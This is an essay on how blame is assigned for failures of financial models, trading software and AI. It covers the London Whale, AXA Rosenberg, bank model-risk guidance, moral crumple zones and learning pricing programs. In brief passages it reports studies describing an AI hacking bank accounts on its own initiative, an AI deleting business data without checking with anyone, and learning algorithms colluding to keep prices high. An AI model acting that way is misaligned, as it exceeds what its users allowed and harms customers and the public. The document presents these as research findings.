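Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported, from the bank's own inquiry, that one formula in the spreadsheets was wrong and lowered the VaR. The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, the change is 0.10, which is 9.5% of the average (1.05) but only 4.8% of the sum (2.10). The market therefore looked about half as volatile as it was. The bank's investigators could not say exactly how much this error had reduced the total VaR. In May 2012 JPMorgan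 went back to the old model, and the office's average VaR for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

The traders lost the money by building positions too large to sell. The error did not cause the loss, though it may have become famous because it is easy to understand. The low VaR removed one obstacle, but an accurate figure probably would not have stopped them. In February another of the bank's risk measures projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, very close to the actual result. ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, reports that an important risk manager dismissed the projection as "garbage".

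### Sloppy or manipulated?

The bank and the Senate investigators studied much of the same evidence and blamed different people. A task force of JPMorgan executives carried out the bank's inquiry. Its July 2012 slides, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), described the investment office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems as "poor". Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, spoke of "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes in the VaR model (IBTimes UK, *JP Morgan Earnings*). The final report of January 2013 also found faults in risk management. The office's risk committee rarely met, some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and the new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the positions grew.

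The bank also partly blamed its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. In a statement quoted by ABF Journal (2013), it said that he "bears ultimate responsibility" but that he had "responded forcefully" once he knew how serious the problem was. The board halved his pay for 2012. Ina Drew, who had run the investment office, gave up two years of pay.

The Senate staff held more than 50 interviews and reviewed 90,000 documents. In the passages that Insider Monkey quotes, they accused the office of having hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, disregarded signs of growing risk and "manipulated models". They also accused the bank of misleading investors and its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and criticized the OCC for missing what was happening. A bank's task force had little reason to accuse its employer of deceiving the government, but senators could be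 expected to ask whether the government had let itself be deceived.

Some observers suspected that the spreadsheet error was deliberate, and Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website of case studies, calls the question disputed. The e-mails show that the traders' side wanted a lower number and pressed for quick approval, but not that anyone planted the error. Under that kind of pressure, an honest mistake can survive just because it is convenient. If the same mistake had doubled the VaR, someone would almost certainly have looked for it within days. "Sloppy" therefore fairly describes the formula but is too mild for the way the bank adopted the model.

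The criminal case was about hidden losses, not the risk model. The traders had to value their positions every day, and as losses grew they chose the most flattering prices they could defend. The exhibits include two figures for the loss on April 10, $5.7 million and $394.7 million. In August 2013 American prosecutors charged Iksil's supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, and a junior trader, Julien Grout, with fraud. Iksil agreed to testify and faced no charges. A Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo, and Grout stayed in France. In July 2017 the prosecutors dropped the case, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony after his public statements and writings. The SEC dropped its case against the two men a month later.

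In September and October 2013 the company agreed to pay American and British regulators about $1 billion in penalties, and it admitted to the SEC that it had broken securities laws. As at Knight, the shareholders ultimately bore the penalty. Nobody charged the analyst who wrote the model or the staff who approved it.

### Barr Rosenberg's silence

Barr Rosenberg, who designed a financial model, did receive a severe personal penalty. He was a pioneer of investing by computer and a founder of AXA Rosenberg, a California firm that managed money for pension funds and other institutions. In the firm's system, a risk model estimated how risky shares were, and a program called the optimizer used those estimates to choose a portfolio with good expected returns and acceptable risk.

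The SEC described the error in two sets of orders, against the firm in February 2011 and against Rosenberg that September. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model, and two programmers wrote the code connecting it to the optimizer. Some figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them properly. If a program expects a risk of 5% to be entered as 5 but receives 0.05, it understates the risk a hundredfold. The optimizer worked correctly on the numbers it received, but because of the error it gave too little weight to some of the risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to a single industry. The error affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost clients about $217 million.

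An employee discovered the problem in June 2009 and told Rosenberg, who instructed colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to correct it right away. The firm kept telling clients that market volatility explained their disappointing returns. Its chief executive learned of the error in November, the SEC in March 2010 and the clients in April. The three AXA Rosenberg companies repaid the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Like Knight, they settled without admitting or denying the findings.

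The SEC punished Rosenberg for hiding the error. Others had written the faulty code, and no programmer faced charges. The case against him rested on what he did after June 2009. The error had been in the system for more than two years by then, but the SEC did not accuse him of knowing about it earlier. A lifetime ban for the coding mistake alone seems very unlikely, given that the SEC later named no individual in its order over Knight's much larger loss.

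The firm was held responsible for both the error and its concealment, while its founder was held responsible only for the concealment. The firm had to compensate clients for their losses from the error, including those from before anyone knew about it, and the SEC also faulted one of its companies for lacking procedures to make sure that the model worked as intended. This division of blame is defensible, because even a careful designer can make a scaling error, but Rosenberg could have reported this one the day he heard of it, even if fear of blame played a part in his silence.

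### Owners, validators and "effective challenge"

Bank supervisors decided in advance who should answer for a wrong model. On April 4, 2011, the Fed and the OCC issued guidance, known by its Fed number, SR 11-7, on "model risk", the chance of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to give each one an owner, who answers for how the bank uses it. Validators who had not built the model were to check its theory, data and results before the bank relied on it and afterward.

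The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are objective, know enough to find a model's weaknesses and can get them fixed. The supervisors wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. They assumed that every model simplifies and that some will be wrong. Under this approach, it is a serious failing if nobody had the job of looking for a model's errors, but an error is not in itself a scandal. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies also based their rules on SR 11-7.

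JPMorgan approved the new VaR model less than ten months after the SR 11-7 guidance appeared. The bank had a validation group, an approval process and written limits, and the validators even noticed that the spreadsheets were prone to error. But they lacked influence. The traders wanted the model at once, and the validators approved it before anyone had automated the calculations. The guidance correctly described what the bank needed, but a bank can follow the procedure without its validators effectively challenging the model.

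On April 17, 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance, which the Fed calls SR 26-2, keeps validation, monitoring and clear responsibilities but is less strict. The OCC bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that supervisors can still criticize a bank if its poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

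The definition of a model is also narrower and now excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it rested on statistical theory. But its famous error was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and a bank short of time might now argue that validators need not check such arithmetic. A program like Knight's router would fall outside the definition.

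### What banks must do about AI

The April guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and said they planned to ask banks how they use AI. The guidance can still cover older kinds of machine learning, such as a statistical model that scores loan applicants. Under a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need.

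Supervisors soon began to fill the gap. By June examiners were asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk categories for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). On November 4 the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

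The OCC's framework sorts systems by how much harm they could do and how much authority the bank has given them, rather than by how advanced they are. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. That is a sensible lesson from cases like Knight's, where very simple code had the power to trade, and it applies to systems that the April definition leaves out.

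Much of the rest of the OCC's framework adapts SR 11-7. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists accountable executives, an owner for each use of AI, a complete inventory, independent testing, and people with the practical ability to step in. The law firm stresses that none of this is enforceable. The framework describes what examiners might consider and what a bank "may" do.

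A generative model is also harder to validate than a VaR model was. A validator at JPMorgan could in principle have opened the spreadsheet and found the wrong divisor. A bank that rents a generative model from an outside company usually cannot inspect how it works, may get different answers to the same question, and may find that the supplier has changed the model since the last test. The OCC accepts in its framework that banks may have to adapt their checks for these reasons. When a model is rented, the executive who answers for it inside the bank will often have had no part in designing it.

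## Does blame move from machines to designers, and why?

In the financial cases, blame mostly ended with people or firms. It had not always started with a machine, and the people blamed were often not the designers.

| Case | First culprit | Official finding | Popular culprit | Scholars' explanation | Who was punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM (1998) | The partners | Lenders who allowed too much leverage, and regulators who missed it | Geniuses who trusted their models | Imitators crowding into the same trades | Nobody, though the partners lost fortunes |
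| Flash crash (2010) | Computerized trading, a glitch or a typing error | One fund's selling program, amplified by other traders' programs | The fund, then Navinder Sarao | Fast traders who deepened the fall, and arbitrage that failed | Sarao, for fraud and spoofing |
| Knight Capital (2012) | A software glitch | A broker without proper controls | The glitch, then the firm | Weak safeguards inside the firm | The company |
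| Mortgage CDOs (2007–08) | David Li's formula | None on the formula itself | Li | Rating agencies' assumptions and bankers' bonuses | Nobody, over the formula |
| London Whale (2012) | Bruno Iksil | Poor management (the bank), or hidden losses and manipulated models (Senate staff) | Iksil and a spreadsheet error | — | The company |
| AXA Rosenberg (2007–11) | Volatile markets | A coding error that the founder hid | — | — | The firm, and the founder for hiding the error |

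Only the discussions of the flash crash and Knight began with machines, and both shifted to people and firms. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

Officials criticized design choices at Knight, whose router had no check on outgoing orders, and at JPMorgan, where Senate staff accused the traders' office of manipulating its models. In other cases they blamed lenders, a fund that used its broker's algorithm, and a founder who had concealed an error. Officials never blamed inventors for their inventions, but magazines and popular books blamed Merton, Scholes and Li.

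The fairest test compares what the same author wrote at two dates, and it does not support the hypothesis that blame moves from machines to designers. The SEC blamed Knight both times. The CFTC first described a legal sale and later accused a spoofer, while MacKenzie shifted his focus from LTCM's partners toward their imitators.

These six cases are famous, mostly American, and costly enough to attract investigators or authors, so they are not a random sample. A firm that loses $2 million to a bad program and writes it off as a glitch leaves no public record, so machines may still get the blame for many small failures. Most of the firms in the six cases also built their own software or models, which makes it hard to separate blame for design from blame for management.

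### Why machines drop out of the story

A program cannot pay damages or go to prison, so anyone who seeks compensation or punishment for a failure has to pursue a person or a company. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) describes a Hong Kong tycoon who lost more than $20 million through an automated investment platform and blamed the man who had sold it to him.

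An agency's mandate narrows the choice further, as it did once the CFTC's enforcement lawyers took up the flash crash. The wording of a standard can also turn what a machine did into something a person or firm failed to do. The market access rule required controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, so regulators treated Knight's four million unwanted trades as a failure to have such controls. In aviation, the wording has pushed blame toward the pilot. The anthropologist Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and they hold the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft. If a plane crashes after a handover that met the standard, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have failed.

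Reporters have their own reasons to look for a person to blame. *A Tech Blame Game*, an essay from the New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE), argues that one reckless individual is easier to understand than an array of unseen forces. It adds that a "bad guy" is reassuring because he lets people go on believing that disasters come from rogues. In *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016) ask whether Sarao was a villain or a butterfly who flapped his wings and unintentionally set off a tornado.

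Firms may prefer to blame something they can fix. Knight could repair "a large bug" and JPMorgan could correct "sloppy implementation", but doubts about whether they should have been taking such risks would threaten their businesses. This is a guess about motives, and AXA Rosenberg doesn't fit it, because it blamed volatile markets instead of a coding error it could have repaired. Its model was its product, so admitting the error was probably more damaging than blaming the markets.

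### The nearest human

Elish thinks blame often stops at the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the plane stall and fall into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators listed poor training and the feedback the pilots got from the plane's systems among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model.

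Elish does not think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians who ran it could not see that it had malfunctioned, and they largely escaped blame. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicized accidents, and her main examples are systems that performed as designed.

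These conditions fit the financial cases fairly well. Knight's accident was sudden and public, but its router was plainly defective, and the technician who missed a server remained anonymous. In the flash crash, the selling algorithm apparently did what its settings told it to, and the headlines were about the fund that used it, not the broker that supplied it. Iksil was also an operator, but he had far too much influence over his own trades to count as a crumple zone.

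The best-known test of the idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The first headlines were about the car, but reporters turned to the driver after the release of a video that showed her looking down just before the impact. The local police chief said that Uber would "likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver.

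The National Transportation Safety Board reported two months later that Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the modified Volvo's built-in automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Elish, that braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability a year after the crash. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The safety board's final report, in November 2019, gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash but also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its poor supervision of drivers and Arizona's weak oversight. The prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime they could prove, while the board had to work out how to prevent another death.

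Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But decades of research show that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them and then reacting in seconds. Google's self-driving team had already decided it could not solve this "handoff problem" and changed its approach. Uber chose a design that depended on a person doing the job well. The criminal courts and much of the press shifted blame from the machine to its operator, not to the people who chose that design.

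### Scapegoats and many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried that nobody would answer for computers' mistakes. In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), she described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) later applied them to machine learning.

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.
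- Bugs: developers shrug off errors as an unavoidable part of software.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights of owners over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Knight's chief executive used the second barrier when he blamed a bug. The first, many hands, helps explain why the SEC punished only the company. The programmers and the technician whose mistakes led to the loss all worked for Knight, so the SEC could hold their employer responsible without deciding how much each had contributed. Many people also contributed to the flash crash, but they worked for rival firms, and the lack of a common employer is a serious obstacle to blaming designers for interaction failures.

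It is less clear that people sincerely treat computers as moral agents. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students. Most (83%) thought computers made decisions or had intentions, but only 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Lange and colleagues think it goes too far to attribute all agency to trading algorithms, which are "not that sophisticated".

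### Machines that learn

For some accidents, it may be unfair to blame anyone. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning while in use, because its behavior comes partly from experiences that neither party chose.

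Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that learns a building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it cannot predict this particular wait. Errors are part of how such a system learns, so its makers cannot remove them all without stopping the learning. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible, and that society will not give them up because they are too useful.

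The manufacturer, however, chose to sell a machine that learns by making mistakes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that it might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning, but he treats this as a separate question and adds that there may have been no safer alternative. He drops the question too early, because a company that cannot predict what its elevators will learn can still program them to answer every call within ten minutes. Designers can be responsible for leaving out limits even when they could not foresee the behavior those limits would have stopped, and the SEC made much the same complaint about Knight.

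Lawyers also reply that people can owe compensation without being at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to do this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Courts could treat an AI system like an employee, whose employer takes on the employee's whole share of liability, or like a product, whose maker pays for defects even if nobody proves carelessness. The European Union applies the product approach to AI released from December 9, 2026. No American state has done so. Either rule would get victims paid, but neither answers Matthias's moral question, because a company can owe money for an accident that nobody deserves blame for.

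Matthias shows that accidents for which nobody is to blame are not new. His example is a technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm. Society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance for many other accidents. Matthias worries that learning machines could make such accidents common. The six financial cases provide little evidence on this, because no official account traced the harm to a program that had learned new behavior while in use.

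### How people divide the blame in experiments

Participants in experiments can assign blame without a deadline, a client or an official mandate. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could override the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

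The result changed when the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. Participants then blamed a human more than a machine in the same role, by about 17 points in the first experiment (786 people) and at least 13 in the second (382 people). They rated a fully autonomous car's blame at 75.6 when it hit the pedestrian on its own, but at 59.5 when a human backup also failed to prevent the crash. The gap between human and machine disappeared in a third experiment, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

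Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and a rumor spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence that he had. However, the researchers combined blame for the car with blame for its manufacturer. Their results therefore show that people blamed the human more than the car and its manufacturer, but cannot show whether blame moved from machines to designers.

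Other studies suggest that makers sometimes receive substantial blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Zhai et al., 2026) cites a study in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, rated the parties separately. In their stories, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user called Henry Brown. In one version Brown tells it to break into the accounts, and the developer had known that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other he asks only for money and goes grocery shopping, the AI decides on the theft, and the developer had skipped proper security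 tests. The 159 British and American participants gave these average ratings for blame, from 0 to 100:

| | Brown asks for the theft | Brown asks only for money |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

When the AI chose the theft, participants blamed the developer most. They blamed the developer far more than the user, by 1.55 standard deviations, and moderately more than the AI, by 0.46.

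In an earlier experiment that told the second story without mentioning a developer, the user scored 49.7 for blame and the AI 73.8. Adding a careless developer significantly reduced the user's blame, but the drop in the AI's blame was too small to rule out chance. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame the developer without blaming the machine any less. The developer had done something wrong in both stories, so the results don't show how people would judge a developer that had tested carefully and still failed to foresee the problem.

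Juries cannot assign blame to a machine. To test where that blame goes instead, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each read two stories in which an AI system contributed to harm, such as by leaking a manuscript or deleting business data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

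Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 36% assigned the AI some fault at least once. Participants who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were barely more likely to do so. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted data "without checking with anyone first" and none to the company behind it.

One possible outcome was for the company to take over the AI's share. Three participants had started with the same division, in percentages, and then went different ways:

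| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, first juror | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, and the second raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third blamed the company less than before, even though the AI could no longer be blamed. In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. By a more forgiving standard, which counts only increases beyond proportional scaling, the figure was 27%. Some of this may be people changing their minds, which the study can't rule out because no comparison group judged the stories twice without the new instruction. The participants also decided alone,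 without lawyers arguing that the company should be held responsible for its product.

The shift can cost victims money, because most American states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault and some refuse it if that share is above a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would let the victim collect the full award, minus a deduction for the victim's own fault, from any one of the companies or users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

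## Which failures come from the optimizer's own behavior?

Knight's programmers could have found their mistakes by reading their own code. In some other failures, careful reading would have revealed little, because the harm came from programs or firms reacting to one another, or from something a program had learned in training. People who still blame the designers argue, reasonably, that somebody chose the objective, the leverage or the training and should be held responsible for the result. The strength of that argument depends on what the designer could have known beforehand.

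### A sensible rule that five funds cannot all follow

An imaginary fund has $100 million of assets, $96 million of debt and $4 million of its own capital. Its managers have a rule to keep leverage at its current 25:1. When prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth $99 million and the capital is down to $3 million, which raises leverage to 33:1. At 25:1, $3 million of capital supports only $75 million of assets, so the fund sells $24 million, or 24% of its original position.

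The same reasoning works for any leverage L and any price fall x. The fall wipes out a share xL of the fund's capital, so the fund must shrink its assets by the same share. The lower price has already shrunk them by x, and the fund has to sell the rest:

share sold = xL − x = x(L − 1).

Selling pushes the price down further. Let λ be the price fall that results from selling one fund's entire position, say 1%, and let N be the number of funds with the same assets and the same rule. The next fall is λNx(L − 1). Compared with the fall that set it off, its size is

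next fall ÷ first fall = λN(L − 1).

With one fund the ratio is 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, so a 1% fall leads to another of 0.24% and the trouble soon dies away. With five funds the ratio is 1.2, and the second fall is bigger than the first. A spiral starts whenever

λN(L − 1) > 1.

It doesn't go on forever, because funds that keep selling have less left to sell. The figures below allow for that.

| Number of funds | First fall | Second fall | Third fall | Fourth fall | Capital each fund loses in the end |
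|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.24% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.20% | 1.08% | 0.68% | 72% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.40% | 4.32% | – | All of it |

The first fall costs every fund 25% of its capital, whatever the others do. A fund on its own loses only another 5 percentage points by selling, but five funds following the same rule each lose another 47, and ten funds following it all go bankrupt in the third round.

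Real markets are more stable than this in some ways, because holdings overlap only partly, funds react at different speeds, and bargain hunters step in. But λ can rise in a panic, when those buyers leave.

An engineer who inspected any one of these funds would find a rule that did what its designers wanted. The rule is the same in every row of the table, and neither N nor λ appears in it. Even if one of the five funds cut its leverage to 10:1 while holding the same assets, the ratio would drop only from 1.2 to 1.05. That fund would have to go below 5:1 to prevent the spiral by itself, and would earn much less on its capital to protect four competitors. The effect of the selling program in the flash crash likewise depended on how often other traders resold each contract.

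### Roulette and poker

Economists call this kind of danger endogenous risk. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) defines it as the risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself, rather than shocks from outside. It requires that people react to what is happening around them and that their reactions change what happens.

Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed so violently under the crowd when it opened on June 10, 2000, that some people clung to the rails. It then stayed closed for over 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step. If thousands of people walk at random, those pushes should roughly cancel out, which Danielsson and Shin presume is why the engineers ignored them. But once the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which made it move more, even though no individual walker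 was doing anything wrong. In later tests, the wobble grew only slightly as people were added, up to 156 of them, but grew sharply with ten more. The bridge had a threshold, like the imaginary funds.

Danielsson and Shin complain that risk managers treat markets like roulette, in which the bets do not affect the wheel, when a crisis is closer to poker. In 1987 about $100 billion of American investments, only about 3% of the market's value, followed "portfolio insurance", a method of limiting losses by selling shares as they fell. Shares fell by around 10% between October 14 and 16. Under their formulas, the portfolio insurers should have sold about $12 billion of shares, but they managed only about $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell when the market opened on Monday, October 19, the day of the crash.

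Danielsson and Shin describe LTCM much as MacKenzie did with his superportfolio, and say that with so many imitators and so much borrowing, a collapse was "a near certainty". This is too confident. Engineers could count the people on a bridge and find the number at which it wobbled, but Danielsson and Shin, writing four years after the collapse, give no comparable threshold for the bond market.

Their practical advice holds up better. A bank that tests its portfolio against a sudden price fall should not assume that others will not react, just as it was not enough to test a model of the bridge against storms. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010), a later and more formal version, describes market risk as a fixed point. Traders act on the risk they perceive, their actions change the actual risk, and the process settles when the two match.

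### The quant funds' bad week

The clearest case after LTCM came in August 2007. Quantitative ("quant") funds used computers to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds more to sell short (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). When the whole market moved, gains on one half were supposed to offset losses on the other. On August 7 and 8 many of these funds lost heavily, although the market rose on both days. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns follow a bell curve, even one such day should practically never happen, so his figure suggests that the model was wrong.

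The funds kept their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore built a simple imitation and ran it on American share prices from 1995 to 2007. Every day their strategy bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold those that had done better. If a share returned Rᵢ yesterday and the average of n shares was Rₘ, its weight in the portfolio was

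−(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/n.

Their strategy lost money in the same three days as the real funds and then won most of it back.

| | August 7 | August 8 | August 9 | August 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 2:1 leverage | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| At 8:1 leverage | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

The second row is more realistic, though Khandani and Lo estimated the 8:1 figure rather than observed it. As competitors moved in, the strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund needed almost four times the leverage to keep earning what it had earned in 1998.

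Khandani and Lo proposed an "unwind hypothesis", in which a large fund or bank sold a quant portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because it faced demands for collateral after losing money on mortgages. The sale hurt everyone who held similar shares. Those firms then cut their own positions on August 8 and 9, which Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". A manager who did nothing all week would have lost less than 2% even at 8:1 leverage, while one who sold on Thursday night would have taken the losses and missed Friday's recovery.

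Several details support this. Prices bounced back, which they would not have done if investors had learned something bad about the companies. Losses were worst in the shares of medium-sized companies, which such funds had most reason to trade. The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when fewer firms ran both bond and share strategies and quant funds held less money.

Khandani and Lo concluded that the losses had "less to do with a breakdown of any specific quantitative algorithms" than with the sudden sale. That conclusion suited Lo, who was also chief scientific officer of an investment firm, AlphaSimplex. But they acknowledged that their evidence was indirect and that they might be "far off the mark". *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011) used records of individual trades, and it kept the main idea but changed the timing. Its simulations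 pointed to a first burst of selling on August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on the morning of August 6. It also partly blamed traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell but who began to withdraw on August 8. In the example of the imaginary funds, their withdrawal corresponds to a rise in λ during the selling.

So the week was an interaction failure, but designers had helped make it possible. Many funds had studied the same price history, found the same patterns and bought risk software from the same few suppliers, which made their portfolios alike. Each fund's designers also chose its leverage. None of them could see how many others had made the same choices.

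### Using rivals as a check

Like the modelers who disliked the Gaussian copula, the traders in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance* (Beunza and Stark, 2009) doubted their models. They got into trouble partly because of how they checked those models.

The two sociologists made more than sixty visits to the trading room of a Wall Street investment bank between December 1999 and March 2003. The traders they studied bet on whether announced mergers would go through. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $50 without a merger and $60 with one, and they are trading at $58. The market is then behaving as if the merger had an 80% chance, because

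(58 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50) = 0.8.

Traders call this calculation "backing out" a probability. If the result is 80% but their own model gives 95%, they look for a problem they may have missed. If their model also gives 80%, they feel safer and may bet more. Beunza and Stark call this practice "reflexive modeling".

This is good practice as long as rivals' mistakes are independent of one's own. It stops working when everyone overlooks the same obstacle, because traders then take reassurance from each other's bets. Beunza and Stark use this to explain how professional merger traders lost a combined $2.8 billion when the European Commission opposed General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in June 2001. The traders had expected the deal to succeed.

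Unlike in forced selling, the bets did not affect the outcome, because European officials did not care how Wall Street had bet. The feedback runs through the traders' confidence, and no single trader's spreadsheet would reveal it. The evidence for the GE case is weaker than for the practice itself. Beunza and Stark reconstructed the disaster from how the desk handled a different merger almost two years later, so they show how such an error could have spread, but they did not observe it happening.

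### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In all these cases people wrote down the rules that the funds followed. With learning programs, nobody has to.

The best-known experiment is by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two competing sellers, each using a program to set its price every round. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. It usually picks the most profitable action and occasionally tries another. Each program received the last round's prices but could not send messages, and its only objective was its own seller's profit.

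After many hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers measured this with

(profit earned − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers act as a single monopoly. The typical result was between 0.7 and 0.9. The programs had also learned to retaliate. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and then both climbed back over several rounds. If human managers behaved like that, economists would call it collusion.

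*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes a similar result in a simulated financial market. Trading programs had private information about an asset's value and had to decide how aggressively to trade on it. Together they would earn more by holding back, because heavy trading reveals the information and moves the price. The programs learned to hold back in two ways. In some conditions they punished each other, trading heavily for a while after a price movement that suggested one of them had traded too aggressively. In other conditions there was no punishment. Programs stopped trading aggressively after an aggressive trade turned out badly by chance, and because they all learned with the same bias, they all ended up holding back. The economists call this second route "artificial stupidity". An inspector who looked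 only for retaliation would miss it, though other investors would be no better off than under the first.

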